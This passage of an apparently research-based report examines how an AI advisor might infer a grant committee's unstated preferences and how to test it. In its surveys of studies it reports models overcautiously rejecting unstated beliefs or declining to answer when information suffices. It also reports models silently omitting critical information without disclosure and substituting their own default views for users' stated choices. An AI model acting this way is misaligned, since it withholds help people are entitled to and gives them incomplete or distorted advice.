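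Three studies from 2026 include some of these. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) uses dialogue from two television comedies, one in English and one in Mandarin, as the hardest part of a larger test. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) takes 50 of its examples from recorded telephone conversations. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) uses short scenes in which the same question can mean different things, and selects 400 difficult ones.

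| Test | Best model | Model's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, English comedy | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87% | 77% |
| Cao and colleagues, Mandarin comedy | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90% | 83% |
| Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, telephone calls | Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 78% |
| Arai and Ren, difficult scenes | OpenAI o3 | 67% | 88% |

The comedy results show that a current model can match or beat people on some tests of implied meaning. But only ten native speakers took the test in each language, and Gemini may have seen the scripts in training, although the researchers changed the characters' names. Most of the other seven models did worse than people, and Llama 3.3 70B averaged only 41 per cent on the English dialogue.

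When models answered wrongly, they usually chose the literal answer. For irony in the Mandarin dialogue, 76 per cent of the models' errors were literal, compared with 15 per cent of people's. In English, the figures were much closer, at 54 and 45 per cent. The share of literal errors fell when models were asked to consider the speaker's mental state first, and rose slightly when they were asked to reason step by step. But in the purpose-written part of the test, models that avoided the literal answer often chose a different wrong one.

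The telephone calls are the most like a committee's transcripts, and models did poorly on them. In one call, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which implies that the family plays golf near home. The models had to classify the implied belief as true or false. Every model in the main comparison except Llama 3.3 70B did worse than guessing. Since "true" was always the right answer at this stage, those models must have tended to reject beliefs that nobody had stated, which could reflect caution as much as misunderstanding.

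Arai and Ren found errors in the opposite direction. In one scene, an older sibling sees a younger one struggling with groceries and confidently asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Models also made too much of small details, such as a speaker's sheepish expression. This test probably exaggerates the gap between models and people, because the researchers chose scenes partly for disagreement between the two and counted people's majority answer as correct.

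Better instructions helped the weaker models, but larger models gained little or nothing. When a prompt led GPT-5 nano through the question, the context and the speaker's likely intention, its accuracy on the full set of scenes rose from 41 to 73 per cent. None of the three studies used meetings where professionals made decisions, so they give only a rough idea of how an advisor would handle a committee's recordings.

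### Five errors

An AI advisor can understand exactly what a member meant by a remark and still give it too much weight, apply it to the wrong case or keep using it for too long.

#### Counting mentions as weights

An advisor that summarises the invented committee's recordings will probably put novelty first, because members bring it up in most of their discussions. But committees talk most about what they disagree on, so how often members mention a criterion doesn't show how important it is to them. Frequency is often a sensible guide in other texts, such as textbooks, where an author who keeps returning to a subject probably thinks it is important. Retrieval can make the advisor's error worse by filling the prompt with remarks about novelty.

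In Lyonnet and colleagues' study of investors, some of the topics that took up the most time predicted almost nothing about later deals, so counting mentions can mislead. Language models may set weights this way when they read a transcript, but that is conjecture. The builders could check their own advisor by giving it two versions of a transcript, one complete and one with the repeated remarks about novelty cut to one. If the rankings differ, the advisor is responding to repetition.

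#### Turning a remark about one case into a standing rule

Suppose a member says of a survey in a remote valley, "I can't support this without a local partner." Software that stores preferences might shorten this to "requires a local partner", and the advisor might then mark down a mathematics project for lacking one. The member was worried about getting landowners' permission, but the software didn't store that reason.

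The closest evidence comes from chatbots that remember their users' preferences. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) gave models 690 requests, each with several stored preferences. The models should have used 988 of the 3,557 preferences and ignored the other 2,569.

The models did well when the researchers asked only which preferences applied. On one of the three data sets, Gemma 4 31B set aside 99 per cent of the preferences that did not apply. The researchers then asked it to answer the requests, using the preferences selectively. GPT-5.4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for leakage, or how far they reflected preferences that Gemma should have set aside, and they averaged 9.44.

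There are two possible explanations. A model might lose track of which preferences apply once it has to write an answer, or it might still be able to tell but become too ready to use them. To find out, Jang and colleagues measured which way a model was leaning just before it labelled each preference:

score = log *p*(apply) − log *p*(suppress)

The study used three prompts. The first asked only for the labels, the second for the labels followed by a fixed phrase, and the third for the labels followed by an answer to the user's request. The researchers took the score before the model wrote any of this, so only the instruction could affect it.

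The instruction to answer the request moved the average score towards "apply" for all four models on all three data sets, a shift that Jang and colleagues call apply bias. The fixed phrase had little effect or moved the score the other way. For Ministral 3 8B, the instruction shifted the score on one data set by about 3.0, enough to raise a 10 per cent probability of "apply" to 70 per cent. But the models could still distinguish the preferences that applied from those that didn't about as well as before.

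They tested two remedies. The first estimates the average shift on separate examples and subtracts it from the score before the model chooses a label. With this correction, Ministral 3 8B correctly set aside 71 per cent of preferences on the same data set, up from 15 per cent. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which builders who use a commercial model may not have.

The second remedy needs no such access. The model first decides which preferences apply, then receives those decisions in a separate query that asks for the answer. Gemma's leakage score fell from 9.44 to 1.06, and the model still used relevant preferences about as well as before. On another data set, leakage fell only from 8.30 to 5.23.

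The results may not carry over to a committee's advisor running on a stronger model, because the four models tested were fairly small, the requests came from chatbot tests, and another language model scored the answers. More reasoning is unlikely to be enough, though, since the versions that reasoned before answering leaked about as much. The second remedy is also easy to copy. Before asking the model for advice, the builders can have it decide whether each stored remark applies to the proposal. They should store each remark with the case it was originally about, so that the model has a basis for deciding.

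#### Taking the reason given for the reason that operated

In a hypothetical case, a committee refuses a project and records in the minutes that it was too expensive. The applicant comes back with a cheaper version. The AI advisor recommends it because the stated objection no longer applies, but the committee refuses it again because its members had doubted all along that the applicant could finish the work alone.

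The members may have cited the budget out of tact, or they may have believed it was their reason. Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study shows that people can be wrong about their own reasons. It is conjecture that such mistakes mislead AI advisors, but it is plausible, because the minutes put the stated reason beside the decision and may not mention the members' real doubt.

The builders can compare the stated reason with the committee's other decisions. If the committee has funded several equally expensive projects, cost can't be the whole explanation. The builders can then use matched proposals to test whether a smaller budget or a second person raises the project's marks.

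#### Ignoring what everyone took for granted

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this error with a robot. Its designer, Alice, writes an objective that rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't mention lava because there is none where she expects the robot to work. When the robot encounters lava in a simulation, it drives straight through because nothing in its objective counts against doing so, even though Alice never decided that lava was acceptable.

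A modern language model would know that robots should avoid lava, but its general knowledge does not cover what a particular committee takes for granted, such as the invented committee's unspoken rule against funding finished projects. An advisor that treats the members' list of criteria as complete could recommend a finished project if it is original and well designed.

A long document can have a similar effect by drawing attention to whatever it covers. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note from a research organisation, describes an informal comparison of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on four scenarios. In one, a senior OpenAI executive is about to meet the leaders of four teams, who all want more computing power. The executive attaches a document with the teams' plans and asks how to decide and handle the meeting.

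The note's author wanted the AI systems to ask whether such an important decision should depend on who argued best in a meeting. Instead, they gave opinionated analyses of the teams' requests. The author thought the detail in the document had distracted them from that broader question. In another scenario, the head of an AI company was deciding whether to pause development after worrying safety tests. The systems again analysed the options at length but rarely questioned how the decision was being made.

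One person reached this tentative judgement after a couple of days' work, without any scoring. The executive had also asked for help with a meeting that was about to start, so some people would have preferred the direct analysis. Forethought accepts that an AI system would be annoying if it kept challenging the question, and suggests that it challenge the question only if the user would be grateful, at least in hindsight.

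The invented committee's advisor could make the same mistake with a forty-page proposal that covers the method in detail but omits who could take over. If it comments only on what the proposal contains, it will write about the method. The builders could ask it to list what a proposal omits before it comments on its contents.

#### Keeping a statement that has lapsed

Two years ago, when the invented committee was short of money, its chair said, "Nothing over £200,000." The budget has since recovered, and members now fund larger projects, though no one announced a change. But software that searches by meaning will still find the chair's remark every time an expensive proposal arrives.

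Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues provide indirect evidence that models are slow to drop such beliefs. They tested whether models revised their answers when a later remark weakened or strengthened something a speaker had implied. For instance, the speaker who lives near the golf course later says, "Unfortunately the house is taking up time", so the family probably isn't playing much golf. In the telephone conversations, GPT-5.4 updated correctly in only 32 per cent of cases, whether the later remark weakened the belief or strengthened it. When the later remark was irrelevant, it kept its original answer in 96 per cent of cases.

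The comparison exaggerates the difference, because keeping the same answer is easier than changing confidence in the right direction. The researchers estimated GPT-5.4's confidence by asking each question ten times, so if it answered "true" all ten times, the estimate could not rise. They also counted a weakened belief as a correct update only if the model had already identified the belief, and the models often hadn't.

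The later remark in these examples also came soon after the first, whereas a committee's rule may lapse over several months without anyone mentioning it. The claim that an advisor will keep applying old statements is therefore partly conjecture. The builders can reduce the risk by storing each statement with its date and the reason for it, such as "March 2024, while the fund was short of money". Once a year, they can ask the members which statements still hold.

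### Treating a statement as evidence

An advisor makes fewer of these errors if it treats a remark as evidence about what members want, which other evidence can outweigh. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed a formal version of this idea for robots, called inverse reward design. The robot does not assume that the designer's stated objective is exactly what she wants. It considers many possible true objectives and asks how likely she would have been to write the stated one if each of them were true. In simplified form, the assumption is

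*P*(stated | true) ∝ exp(β × *V*)

*V* is how well the stated objective works out, judged by the true one, in the situations the designer had in mind. The number β plays the same part as in inverse reinforcement learning, but here it represents her assumed skill at writing objectives. The higher it is, the more the robot relies on what she wrote. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards:

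*P*(true | stated) ∝ *P*(stated | true) × *P*(true)

Alice's true objective might penalise lava or ignore it. Both possibilities lead to the same behaviour where there is no lava, so her stated objective is equally good evidence for either. The robot remains unsure whether her true objective penalises lava, and if it is also programmed to avoid risks it is unsure about, it goes around. In the researchers' simulations, this approach did substantially better than following the stated objective literally.

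Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method with the way people interpret language. Someone who says that some of the apples are red usually implies that not all of them are, because otherwise she would have said "all". Similarly, a designer's silence is informative only about things that came up in the situations she considered.

This reasoning needs adjusting for a committee. Alice writes for a robot that knows only what she tells it, so she has a reason to mention everything that matters in the places she expects it to work. Committee members talk to colleagues who share many of their assumptions, so they don't say that they dislike one-person projects, even though such projects come up all the time. An advisor that applied the robot's reasoning directly would wrongly conclude that they don't mind them.

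The method does allow for preferences that people can't express. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the possible true objectives need not be the same as the ones a designer can state. An advisor could therefore consider the preference "wants a second person who can finish the work" even if no member has ever said so, but only if its builders had included that possibility.

#### A worked example

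A member of the invented committee says, "We need more novel work." She may mean that novelty should always count in a proposal's favour. Or she may be reacting to a dull set of proposals, or repeating what the foundation's director said last week.

Suppose the builders think, before hearing the remark, that there is a 0.3 probability that novelty is a standing criterion for her. They estimate that she would have a 0.6 chance of making the remark if it is, and a 0.3 chance if it isn't. The probability after the remark is then

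(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.39 ≈ 0.46

The remark raises the probability that novelty is a standing criterion, but only to 0.46. A literal reading would put it at 1, which assumes that nobody would say this unless novelty were a standing criterion. Since 0.46 leaves the question open, the sensible next step is to ask her whether she means this round or every round. Even if she says every round, the calculation doesn't show how much weight novelty should get.

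The starting probability could come from the criteria of similar committees or from this committee's past decisions. If it comes from past decisions, the builders shouldn't count those decisions again as separate evidence. To estimate the other two numbers, they could use matched proposals to find out which members reward novelty, then count how often members of each group make remarks like this one. Five members are too few for a reliable count, so the builders would need records from other committees or have to guess. They could also ask a language model for estimates, but those would be guesses too until somebody checked them. In inverse reward design, β is also an assumption about the designer.

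Since the numbers are rough, the builders should try a range. If the starting probability that novelty is a standing criterion is between 0.2 and 0.4, and the remark is between 1.5 and 3 times as likely when it is as when it is not, the updated probability is between 0.27 and 0.67. Even 0.67 is too low to justify writing "the committee wants novelty" in the prompt as a settled fact.

If the member made the same remark on five occasions and the AI counted each as independent evidence, the probability would rise to 0.93. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes a similar independence assumption, that when a designer writes a separate objective for each of several situations, each objective depends only on what she really wants and on that situation. The assumption is much less reasonable in a meeting, where people repeat themselves, echo each other and borrow phrases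 from the published criteria, so five remarks with the same source may provide little more evidence than one.

### What developers tell their models

Companies that make language models also publish rules on how the models should interpret instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to consider the intention and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the rules also cover instructions that leave out details. When instructions conflict, models should prioritize the "letter and spirit" of the one with higher authority. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says models should try to understand the user's goals and clarify assumptions and uncertain details.

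Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks its model, Claude, to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to pay attention to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. This covers both the advisor that misses a hint and the one that reads an insult into an offer of help. Similarly, Anthropic says that Claude's other training and instructions should be consistent with the constitution's spirit as well as its letter.

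These documents describe what the companies want their models to do, and the tests of implied meaning show that models don't always do it. The documents also contain no method for deciding how much weight to give a particular remark. A member whose remark appears in a transcript was talking to her colleagues, perhaps years earlier and about a different proposal, not instructing the advisor.

The builders therefore need to tell the advisor in the prompt how to use the recordings. They might write, "Treat each quoted remark as evidence of what the committee wants. Check which proposal it was about, when the member said it and whether later decisions agree with it." The advisor may not follow this, just as the models that Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested did not always follow the costs in their prompts. The builders can test this by adding a remark clearly irrelevant to the proposal and seeing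 whether the recommendation changes.

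## Whether an inferred preference should guide advice

An advisor that infers committee members' unstated preferences may attribute to them views that none of them hold. Suppose a committee rejects two marine biology proposals because their budgets are weak, and its advisor concludes that members dislike the field. The advisor will then mark down every marine biology project, and members may never find out why.

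### How models fill gaps

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how often models make unsupported claims about people. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users, then asked the models to do personal tasks such as choosing a birthday gift for the user or describing the user's home. Another model judged every claim in the answers. Depending on the model, 35 to 49 per cent of claims went beyond what the three facts supported. On average, 31 per cent of claims were invented and about 11 per cent were stereotypes.

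Some of the tasks were hard to complete without inventing details, since three facts about a stranger are not enough to describe their home. The rate of unsupported claims was 58 per cent for homes and 27 per cent for gifts. Models also invented achievements for letters of recommendation, which normally mention achievements. An advisor that has to write up "the committee's reasons" may also invent details to make the account complete. But when Sun and colleagues only asked the models to list what they could infer and give their evidence, the judge rejected less than 5 per cent of the inferences. Builders could therefore ask for inferences in a separate step, before the advisor writes its advice.

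An assistant can also draw a false inference from a true fact about the user. *PersEvalBench* (2026) describes a user who once skipped an expensive trip to Las Vegas but says, while planning a child's birthday, that budget is not a concern. An assistant that looks for a cheap party treats one past choice as a lasting trait. In another example, a user who can only manage private sessions adds that she would prefer a female practitioner "if possible", and the assistant makes this mild preference its main filter.

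*PersonaMem-v2* (2025) found that models identified users' preferences correctly 49 per cent of the time when those preferences matched common stereotypes, and 33 per cent when they went against them. Accuracy fell to 17.5 per cent when models had to distinguish other people's preferences from the user's own. Models may therefore attribute preferences to the wrong person in transcripts where five members discuss each other's views.

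More information about a person may not help much. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a study by Peng and colleagues in which language models simulated individuals. Accuracy was 0.748 with a full profile, 0.746 with 14 demographic facts and 0.734 with no profile, so most of the accuracy came from the model's existing assumptions about people.

Models also have their own default preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested had a measurable attitude to risk when its instructions left a trade-off open, although the models' preferences changed with how the options were presented.

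These defaults can have more influence when a model tries to serve people's deeper interests. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models vote on behalf of simulated Americans. On issues that divide experts, GPT-4o's votes matched its own default position for 63 per cent of voters when it predicted how they would vote, and for 83 per cent when it judged what would be best for them in the long term. Judging long-term interests also brought votes closer to expert opinion on issues where experts largely agree, but the models' defaults already matched expert opinion on those issues. The models are now old and the voters were simulated, but there is a clear risk that an advisor told to pursue what a committee "really" wants will recommend what the model would choose anyway.

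### The case for keeping to what was said

A member can check a quotation against the recording, explain what she meant by it or say that she has changed her mind. She would find it much harder to dispute a preference that software has inferred from 40 decisions. If she proposes funding fewer lone researchers, her colleagues can also ask her to defend that criterion. If an advisor infers it instead, the ranking can change without anyone having proposed the criterion.

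Decision-makers sometimes leave a preference unstated on purpose. The invented committee may have considered a rule against one-person projects and dropped it because members could not agree. An advisor that infers the rule from the majority's votes would give the majority a rule it failed to win in the meeting. A member may also leave a criterion unstated because she is trying not to apply it. If she knows that famous laboratories impress her too easily, she will not want the advisor to learn the same bias.

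### The case for going beyond it

An advisor that takes instructions literally can fail the person it serves, for example by repeatedly recommending brilliant projects that the committee rejects in ten minutes. People may not realise that their instructions are the problem. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared AI agents that followed people's written instructions with agents that learned from their choices. About three-quarters of the subjects conveyed their preferences at least as well through choices as through instructions. Those who delegated to the instruction-following agent expected it to do better than the other, but on average it did worse.

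An advisor that follows only the stated preferences can also end up making assumptions. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, asked four models questions that the stated preferences could not settle. For example, a ranking of single items doesn't show whether someone would prefer their favourite item or twenty lower-ranked ones. The models almost always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, and rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. If an advisor fills such gaps, the committee's past decisions are a better source than the model's defaults.

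The advisor could instead tell the committee that a preference is missing, without inferring it. Hosseini and colleagues found that models did this more often when "not enough information" was among the possible answers. On some questions, though, Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose that option even when the preferences were enough to determine the answer.

### The same dispute in law

Judges have long argued about a similar question when interpreting statutes. The Congressional Research Service (2018), which advises the US Congress, describes two main theories. Purposivists and textualists both accept that Congress makes the law and judges should follow it, but purposivists prioritize interpretations that advance a statute's purpose, while textualists concentrate on its text.

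Purposivists begin with the problem Congress wanted to solve. In *Holy Trinity Church v. United States* (1892), a New York church had hired an English clergyman despite a law against bringing in foreigners under contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". The Supreme Court accepted that the words covered him but decided that Congress had meant to keep out cheap manual labour, so the law did not apply. Purposivists argue that legislators can't foresee every case, and that a judge who applies their words to a case they never considered may defeat what they were trying to do.

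Textualists do not defend literal reading. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the majority held that a man who offered to trade a gun for drugs had "used" a firearm in a drug crime. Justice Antonin Scalia, a textualist, dissented. He argued that someone who asks whether you use a cane wants to know whether you walk with one, not whether you display an antique one in your hall.

In *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?*, Manning (2006) writes as a textualist. He agrees that words have meaning only in context, but he puts evidence of how reasonable people use words ahead of evidence of how they solve problems. His main reason is that statutes are often awkward compromises, and legislators can limit a compromise only if judges respect the details of its wording. A judge who extends a law to serve its purpose better may give back to one side something it had conceded. Textualists also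 doubt that anyone can find the single purpose of a body with hundreds of members.

Critics reply that the text settles less than textualists claim. *Textualism's Defining Moment* argues that textualist judges face at least twelve kinds of analytical choice in hard cases, and that the textual evidence does not constrain the Supreme Court's results. In practice, textualists and purposivists also share some tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* notes that textualist judges sometimes consider how a law operates, which resembles asking, as purposivists do, what problem Congress had in mind.

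The textualist argument applies best to a committee's published criteria, which members may have negotiated word by word and which applicants rely on. An advisor should be slow to go beyond their wording. The argument is weaker for remarks in meetings, because nobody voted on their wording and they contain no compromise to protect. An advisor's builders can also ask the people who wrote the words what they meant, which judges usually cannot do.

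### A criterion the members would disown

Asking decision-makers about an inferred preference is awkward when the answer could embarrass them. Suppose the builders find that the invented committee funded 9 of 12 proposals from its members' own universities and 12 of the other 28. The odds of funding were 9 to 3 for the first group and 12 to 16 for the second, an odds ratio of 4. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 18, so chance could explain the difference. If the pattern is real, affiliation is a criterion in the sense that it affects which proposals win, and an advisor that copied the pattern would predict the committee's decisions better.

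Stuart Armstrong's *Learning (meta-)preferences* offers a way to decide whether an inferred preference should guide advice. He calls anything that can lead a person to a particular decision a factor. A factor, such as prejudice, is unendorsed if she does not want it to influence her. He also describes "decision desiderata", properties such as consistency over time that people want their decisions to have but that are often missing. In his rough model, an AI system starts from the preferences that someone's behaviour reveals and corrects them only for what she would, at some level, regard as bias.

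The builders therefore need the members to agree, on reflection, that an inferred criterion should guide the decision. If members reject the preference for their own universities, the advisor should leave it out and tell them about the pattern, which they could otherwise repeat without noticing. Deleting university names from the files may not be enough, because a model fine-tuned on the decisions could still learn the preference from clues such as laboratory names.

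Members might instead give the respectable reason that they know the laboratories at their own universities and so have better information about who can finish a project. The builders can test this explanation with matched proposals that give members equally good information about an unfamiliar laboratory.

### A committee with no single intention

Endorsement assumes that a committee can endorse a preference as a group. Suppose only three members of the invented committee attend a meeting, and all three agree that a project deserves money only if it is original and the team can finish it.

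| Member | Original? | Can finish? | Fund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. Two of the three think the project is original, two think the team can finish it, and two vote against it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), they proved that no voting procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual judgements, count members equally, treat all questions in the same way and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

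The committee funds the project if its votes on the two criteria determine the decision, but refuses it, without a shared reason, if members vote on the decision alone. An advisor that reads the transcript might try to explain why the committee refused a project that met both criteria by inferring a hidden objection to the applicant, though none of the three members has one. Builders can avoid this error by recording each member's judgements separately and telling the advisor that members may refuse a project for different reasons.

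Numerical marks raise a similar question. If three members give one project 9, 9 and 2 and another 6, 6 and 6, choosing the highest total favours the first project, while choosing the highest minimum favours the second. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three current models 1,200 cases in which these two rules favoured different options for a pair of users. When the users did not say who should decide how to combine their ratings, the models picked an option in 93 to 98 per cent of responses. When the users kept that decision for themselves, the models almost never picked one. They nearly always explained which rule led to which option and asked the users to choose.

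One sentence in the prompt was therefore enough to let the users choose the rule. Du's cases had clear numbers and only two people, so an advisor may be less careful with a messy transcript. Without such an instruction, a committee will probably get a single recommendation based on a rule it did not choose.

### A summary that changes what people want

Suppose the advisor tells the invented committee, "You avoid projects that depend on one person." A member who had barely thought about this criterion may accept the description and apply the criterion more strictly. The next year's decisions will then seem to confirm the summary. People often construct preferences as they answer questions, so a confident summary could easily shape those preferences.

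Experiments with false feedback suggest that a wrong summary of people's views can change those views. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked people for their opinions on political issues, secretly changed some of the answers and showed them back. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. When the researchers asked again, participants' attitudes had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was larger among people who had also given arguments for the altered answers. Committee members may have firmer views about grants than these participants had about politics, but an advisor could repeat a wrong summary at every meeting.

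Asking for endorsement does not solve this, because an AI system can influence what people endorse by choosing the questions, as Armstrong points out. Members would probably say yes to "Should we protect the fund from avoidable failures?" and no to "Should we refuse researchers who cannot afford a team?", although both could describe the same criterion. He suggests inferring preferences from data the system cannot influence, such as a person's behaviour over the past year.

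The invented committee should therefore keep a separate record of the 40 decisions it made before it began using the advisor. Members should mark proposals before they see any summary, and the summary should include the cases that do not fit it. Some change in members' preferences is welcome. For example, a member who sees the figures on her own university and resolves to do better has changed her preferences for a good reason.

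### Whether preferences are the right target

Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors make a more basic objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Preferences change over time, depend on context and can be morally unacceptable, so the authors doubt that an AI system should aim to satisfy them. They argue that it should instead meet standards that suit its role, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. They think a general-purpose system should act like a good assistant, who does not claim to be certain what someone wants or assume that a preference in one context holds in another. When a choice is hard, the assistant helps the person understand it without pretending to know which option is better.

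A standard for grant advisors might require them to report the evidence accurately and treat applicants fairly. If the invented committee's members looked at the figures on their own universities and decided that they liked the arrangement, an advisor that served their endorsed preferences would go along with it, but one that met the standard would not.

The obvious reply is that no standard for good advice can determine whether a river survey deserves money more than a new instrument, because that depends on what the committee wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that assistants must still learn each user's preferences, and think matching those preferences can be enough for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another. Ranking grants by fixed criteria is arguably such a task, at least until a proposal raises a moral dilemma.

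The standards may not end the disagreement, because the foundation, the members and the rejected applicants may have different ideas of fairness, and someone has to settle whose idea counts. But a written standard is easier for them to contest than the preferences inside an advisor. It seems sensible to use inferred preferences to rank projects and agreed standards to limit how the advisor may use those preferences.

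### Acting silently, disclosing or asking first

An advisor that has inferred a preference can apply it without comment, apply it and tell the committee, or ask before applying it.

| Practice | What the invented committee sees | Cost | When it is defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act silently | A lower rank for the project | Nobody can correct a wrong inference | Trivial matters that members can see and undo, such as the layout of a summary |
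| Disclose | "I took off three marks because only the applicant could finish this. I inferred the criterion from your past decisions." | More to read, and the explanation may shape members' views | The evidence is strong and members can reverse the adjustment before they decide |
| Ask first | "Should it count against this project that only the applicant could finish it?" | Members' time, and the question may suggest an answer | The evidence is weak, the stakes are high or members may disown the criterion |

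*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) shows that silently applying a user's preference can deprive them of critical information. The study tested five models on 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health and money. All five left out critical information more often when their memory included a note that the user preferred short, simple answers. The share of answers with such a gap rose from 16 to 64 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4 to 14 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5. Between 78 and 96 per cent of the answers with gaps gave no sign that anything was missing.

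Inferred preferences had a smaller effect. In an unrelated chat, the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The models usually saved this as a general trait, and four of the five then left out critical information more often on other subjects. Part of the increase came from having any earlier chat, regardless of what the user said. Other models graded the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain.

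Disclosure only partly solved the problem. In a version where the user also asked for simplicity, Cahyono instructed the models to keep critical information and say when they had left details out. The share of Gemini's answers that left out critical information without saying so fell from 54 to 5 per cent, but the share that left out anything critical fell only from 68 to 58 per cent. Four of the five models restored more of the content when they first listed, without seeing the user's profile, what the user needed to know. The invented committee's advisor could likewise rank the proposals without any inferred preferences, rank them again with those preferences, and show members both rankings.

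Disclosure also requires the advisor to know where each preference came from. Sun and colleagues recommend labelling stored information as stated, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence. They also recommend treating inferences without a link as hypotheses. Forethought suggests that an AI system raise unrequested considerations under their own heading, for instance as something to "flag separately", so that readers don't mistake them for part of the answer. Forethought also recommends that the system ask clarifying questions when it lacks context and give a direct recommendation once it has enough. A committee that has to approve a dozen inferred criteria for every proposal will soon approve them without reading, so builders should have the advisor ask only about inferences that could change the decision.

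#### Consent to the use of recorded meetings

The members of the invented committee agreed to be recorded, but not necessarily to have software search the recordings for criteria nobody stated. Federal Reserve officials believed that staff had erased their tapes, but later learned that the recordings had been used beyond their original purpose. The European Union's data protection law generally forbids organisations to collect personal data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. Whether building an advisor is compatible with keeping minutes will depend on what the members were told.

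Builders should ask members for consent even where the law does not require it. They should explain that they will look for unstated preferences, and say who will see the results and whether the advisor will link those preferences to individual members. Consent means little if a member fears losing her seat for refusing, so members should be able to refuse privately. But if the advisor leaves out the remarks of members who refuse, it will reflect only the views of those who agreed.

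She may also withdraw her consent later, which would mean retraining a fine-tuned model, so builders should keep recordings out of training unless every speaker has agreed. Applicants have no say, although members discuss them by name and sometimes unkindly. The builders can remove names and personal comments before giving the advisor a transcript. If they cannot get consent for old recordings, they can use the decision files and new interviews instead.

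## Testing whether an advisor has captured the preferences

An advisor can quote the committee's criteria correctly, sound like its members and still recommend the wrong projects. The advisor's builders can check for this by having it predict decisions it hasn't seen, changing one feature of a proposal at a time, removing remarks from the record, and asking members whether they recognise the criteria it has inferred.

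### Predicting held-out decisions

A held-out decision is a past decision that the builders keep from the advisor while they build it and then use to test it. The invented committee has 40 files, so the builders might build the advisor from 20 and ask it to predict the decisions in the other 20. They also have to hold back the recordings and interviews in which members discuss those 20 proposals, because otherwise the advisor could look up the answers.

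The score means little without a baseline, which is the score of a simple rule that needs no advisor. The committee funded 21 of its 40 proposals, so always answering "fund" would be right 52.5 per cent of the time. The table compares this rule with three others.

| Rule (invented committee) | Correct out of 40 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always fund | 21 | 52.5% |
| Fund only novel projects | 21 | 52.5% |
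| Fund only proposals from members' own universities | 25 | 62.5% |
| Fund only projects that don't depend on one person | 29 | 72.5% |

Members talk about novelty constantly, but it predicts their decisions no better than always answering "fund". The staffing rule does much better, so an advisor that has read years of transcripts ought to beat it. The builders found the staffing pattern using all 40 files, so the rule's score here is inflated. The comparison should use the same held-out files for both the rule and the advisor.

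Suppose the advisor predicts 15 of the 20 held-out decisions correctly, or 75 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 53 to 89 per cent by Wilson's method and 51 to 91 per cent by the more cautious Clopper-Pearson method. The advisor is therefore probably better than always answering "fund", but the test gives no real evidence that it is better than the staffing rule.

Even the advisor's lead over always answering "fund" depends on a few cases. Suppose the committee funded 11 of the 20, so always answering "fund" scores 11. The advisor's answers differ only when it says "refuse". If it does so eight times and is right six times, it gains six correct answers, loses two, and scores 15. If each of those eight cases were a coin toss, the advisor would do at least this well about one time in seven.

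The builders can test the advisor on all 40 files through cross-validation, rebuilding it several times and holding out a different group of files each time. With 30 correct predictions out of 40, the interval narrows to roughly 60 to 86 per cent. However, the builders have read all the files and may write what they learned into every version. They can avoid this problem by storing the advisor's prediction before each new meeting and showing it to nobody until the members have voted. This takes longer, but it also reveals whether the committee's preferences have changed.

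#### Past mistakes count as correct answers

Scoring an advisor by how often it agrees with past decisions assumes that every decision was right. The rule that favours members' own universities scores ten percentage points higher than always answering "fund", although members would probably disown it. An advisor that leaves this preference out may lose points in the cases where its advice is better than the committee's decision.

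The builders should therefore look at the disagreements one by one. They can show members the disputed proposals again, without naming the applicants' institutions or saying who recommended what. If members now side with the advisor, the original decision may have been a mistake. The builders should mix in some proposals on which the advisor and the committee agreed, because members may change their minds about those too.

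An advisor can also score well with the wrong criterion, such as a dislike of small budgets that happens to predict the same refusals as the concern about staffing.

#### How consistent the committee is

No advisor can predict every decision of a committee that would decide some cases differently on another day. To estimate how often decisions would change, the builders can ask members to judge some old proposals again once they have had time to forget the details. Members who recognise a proposal may repeat their old answer from memory and seem more consistent than they are.

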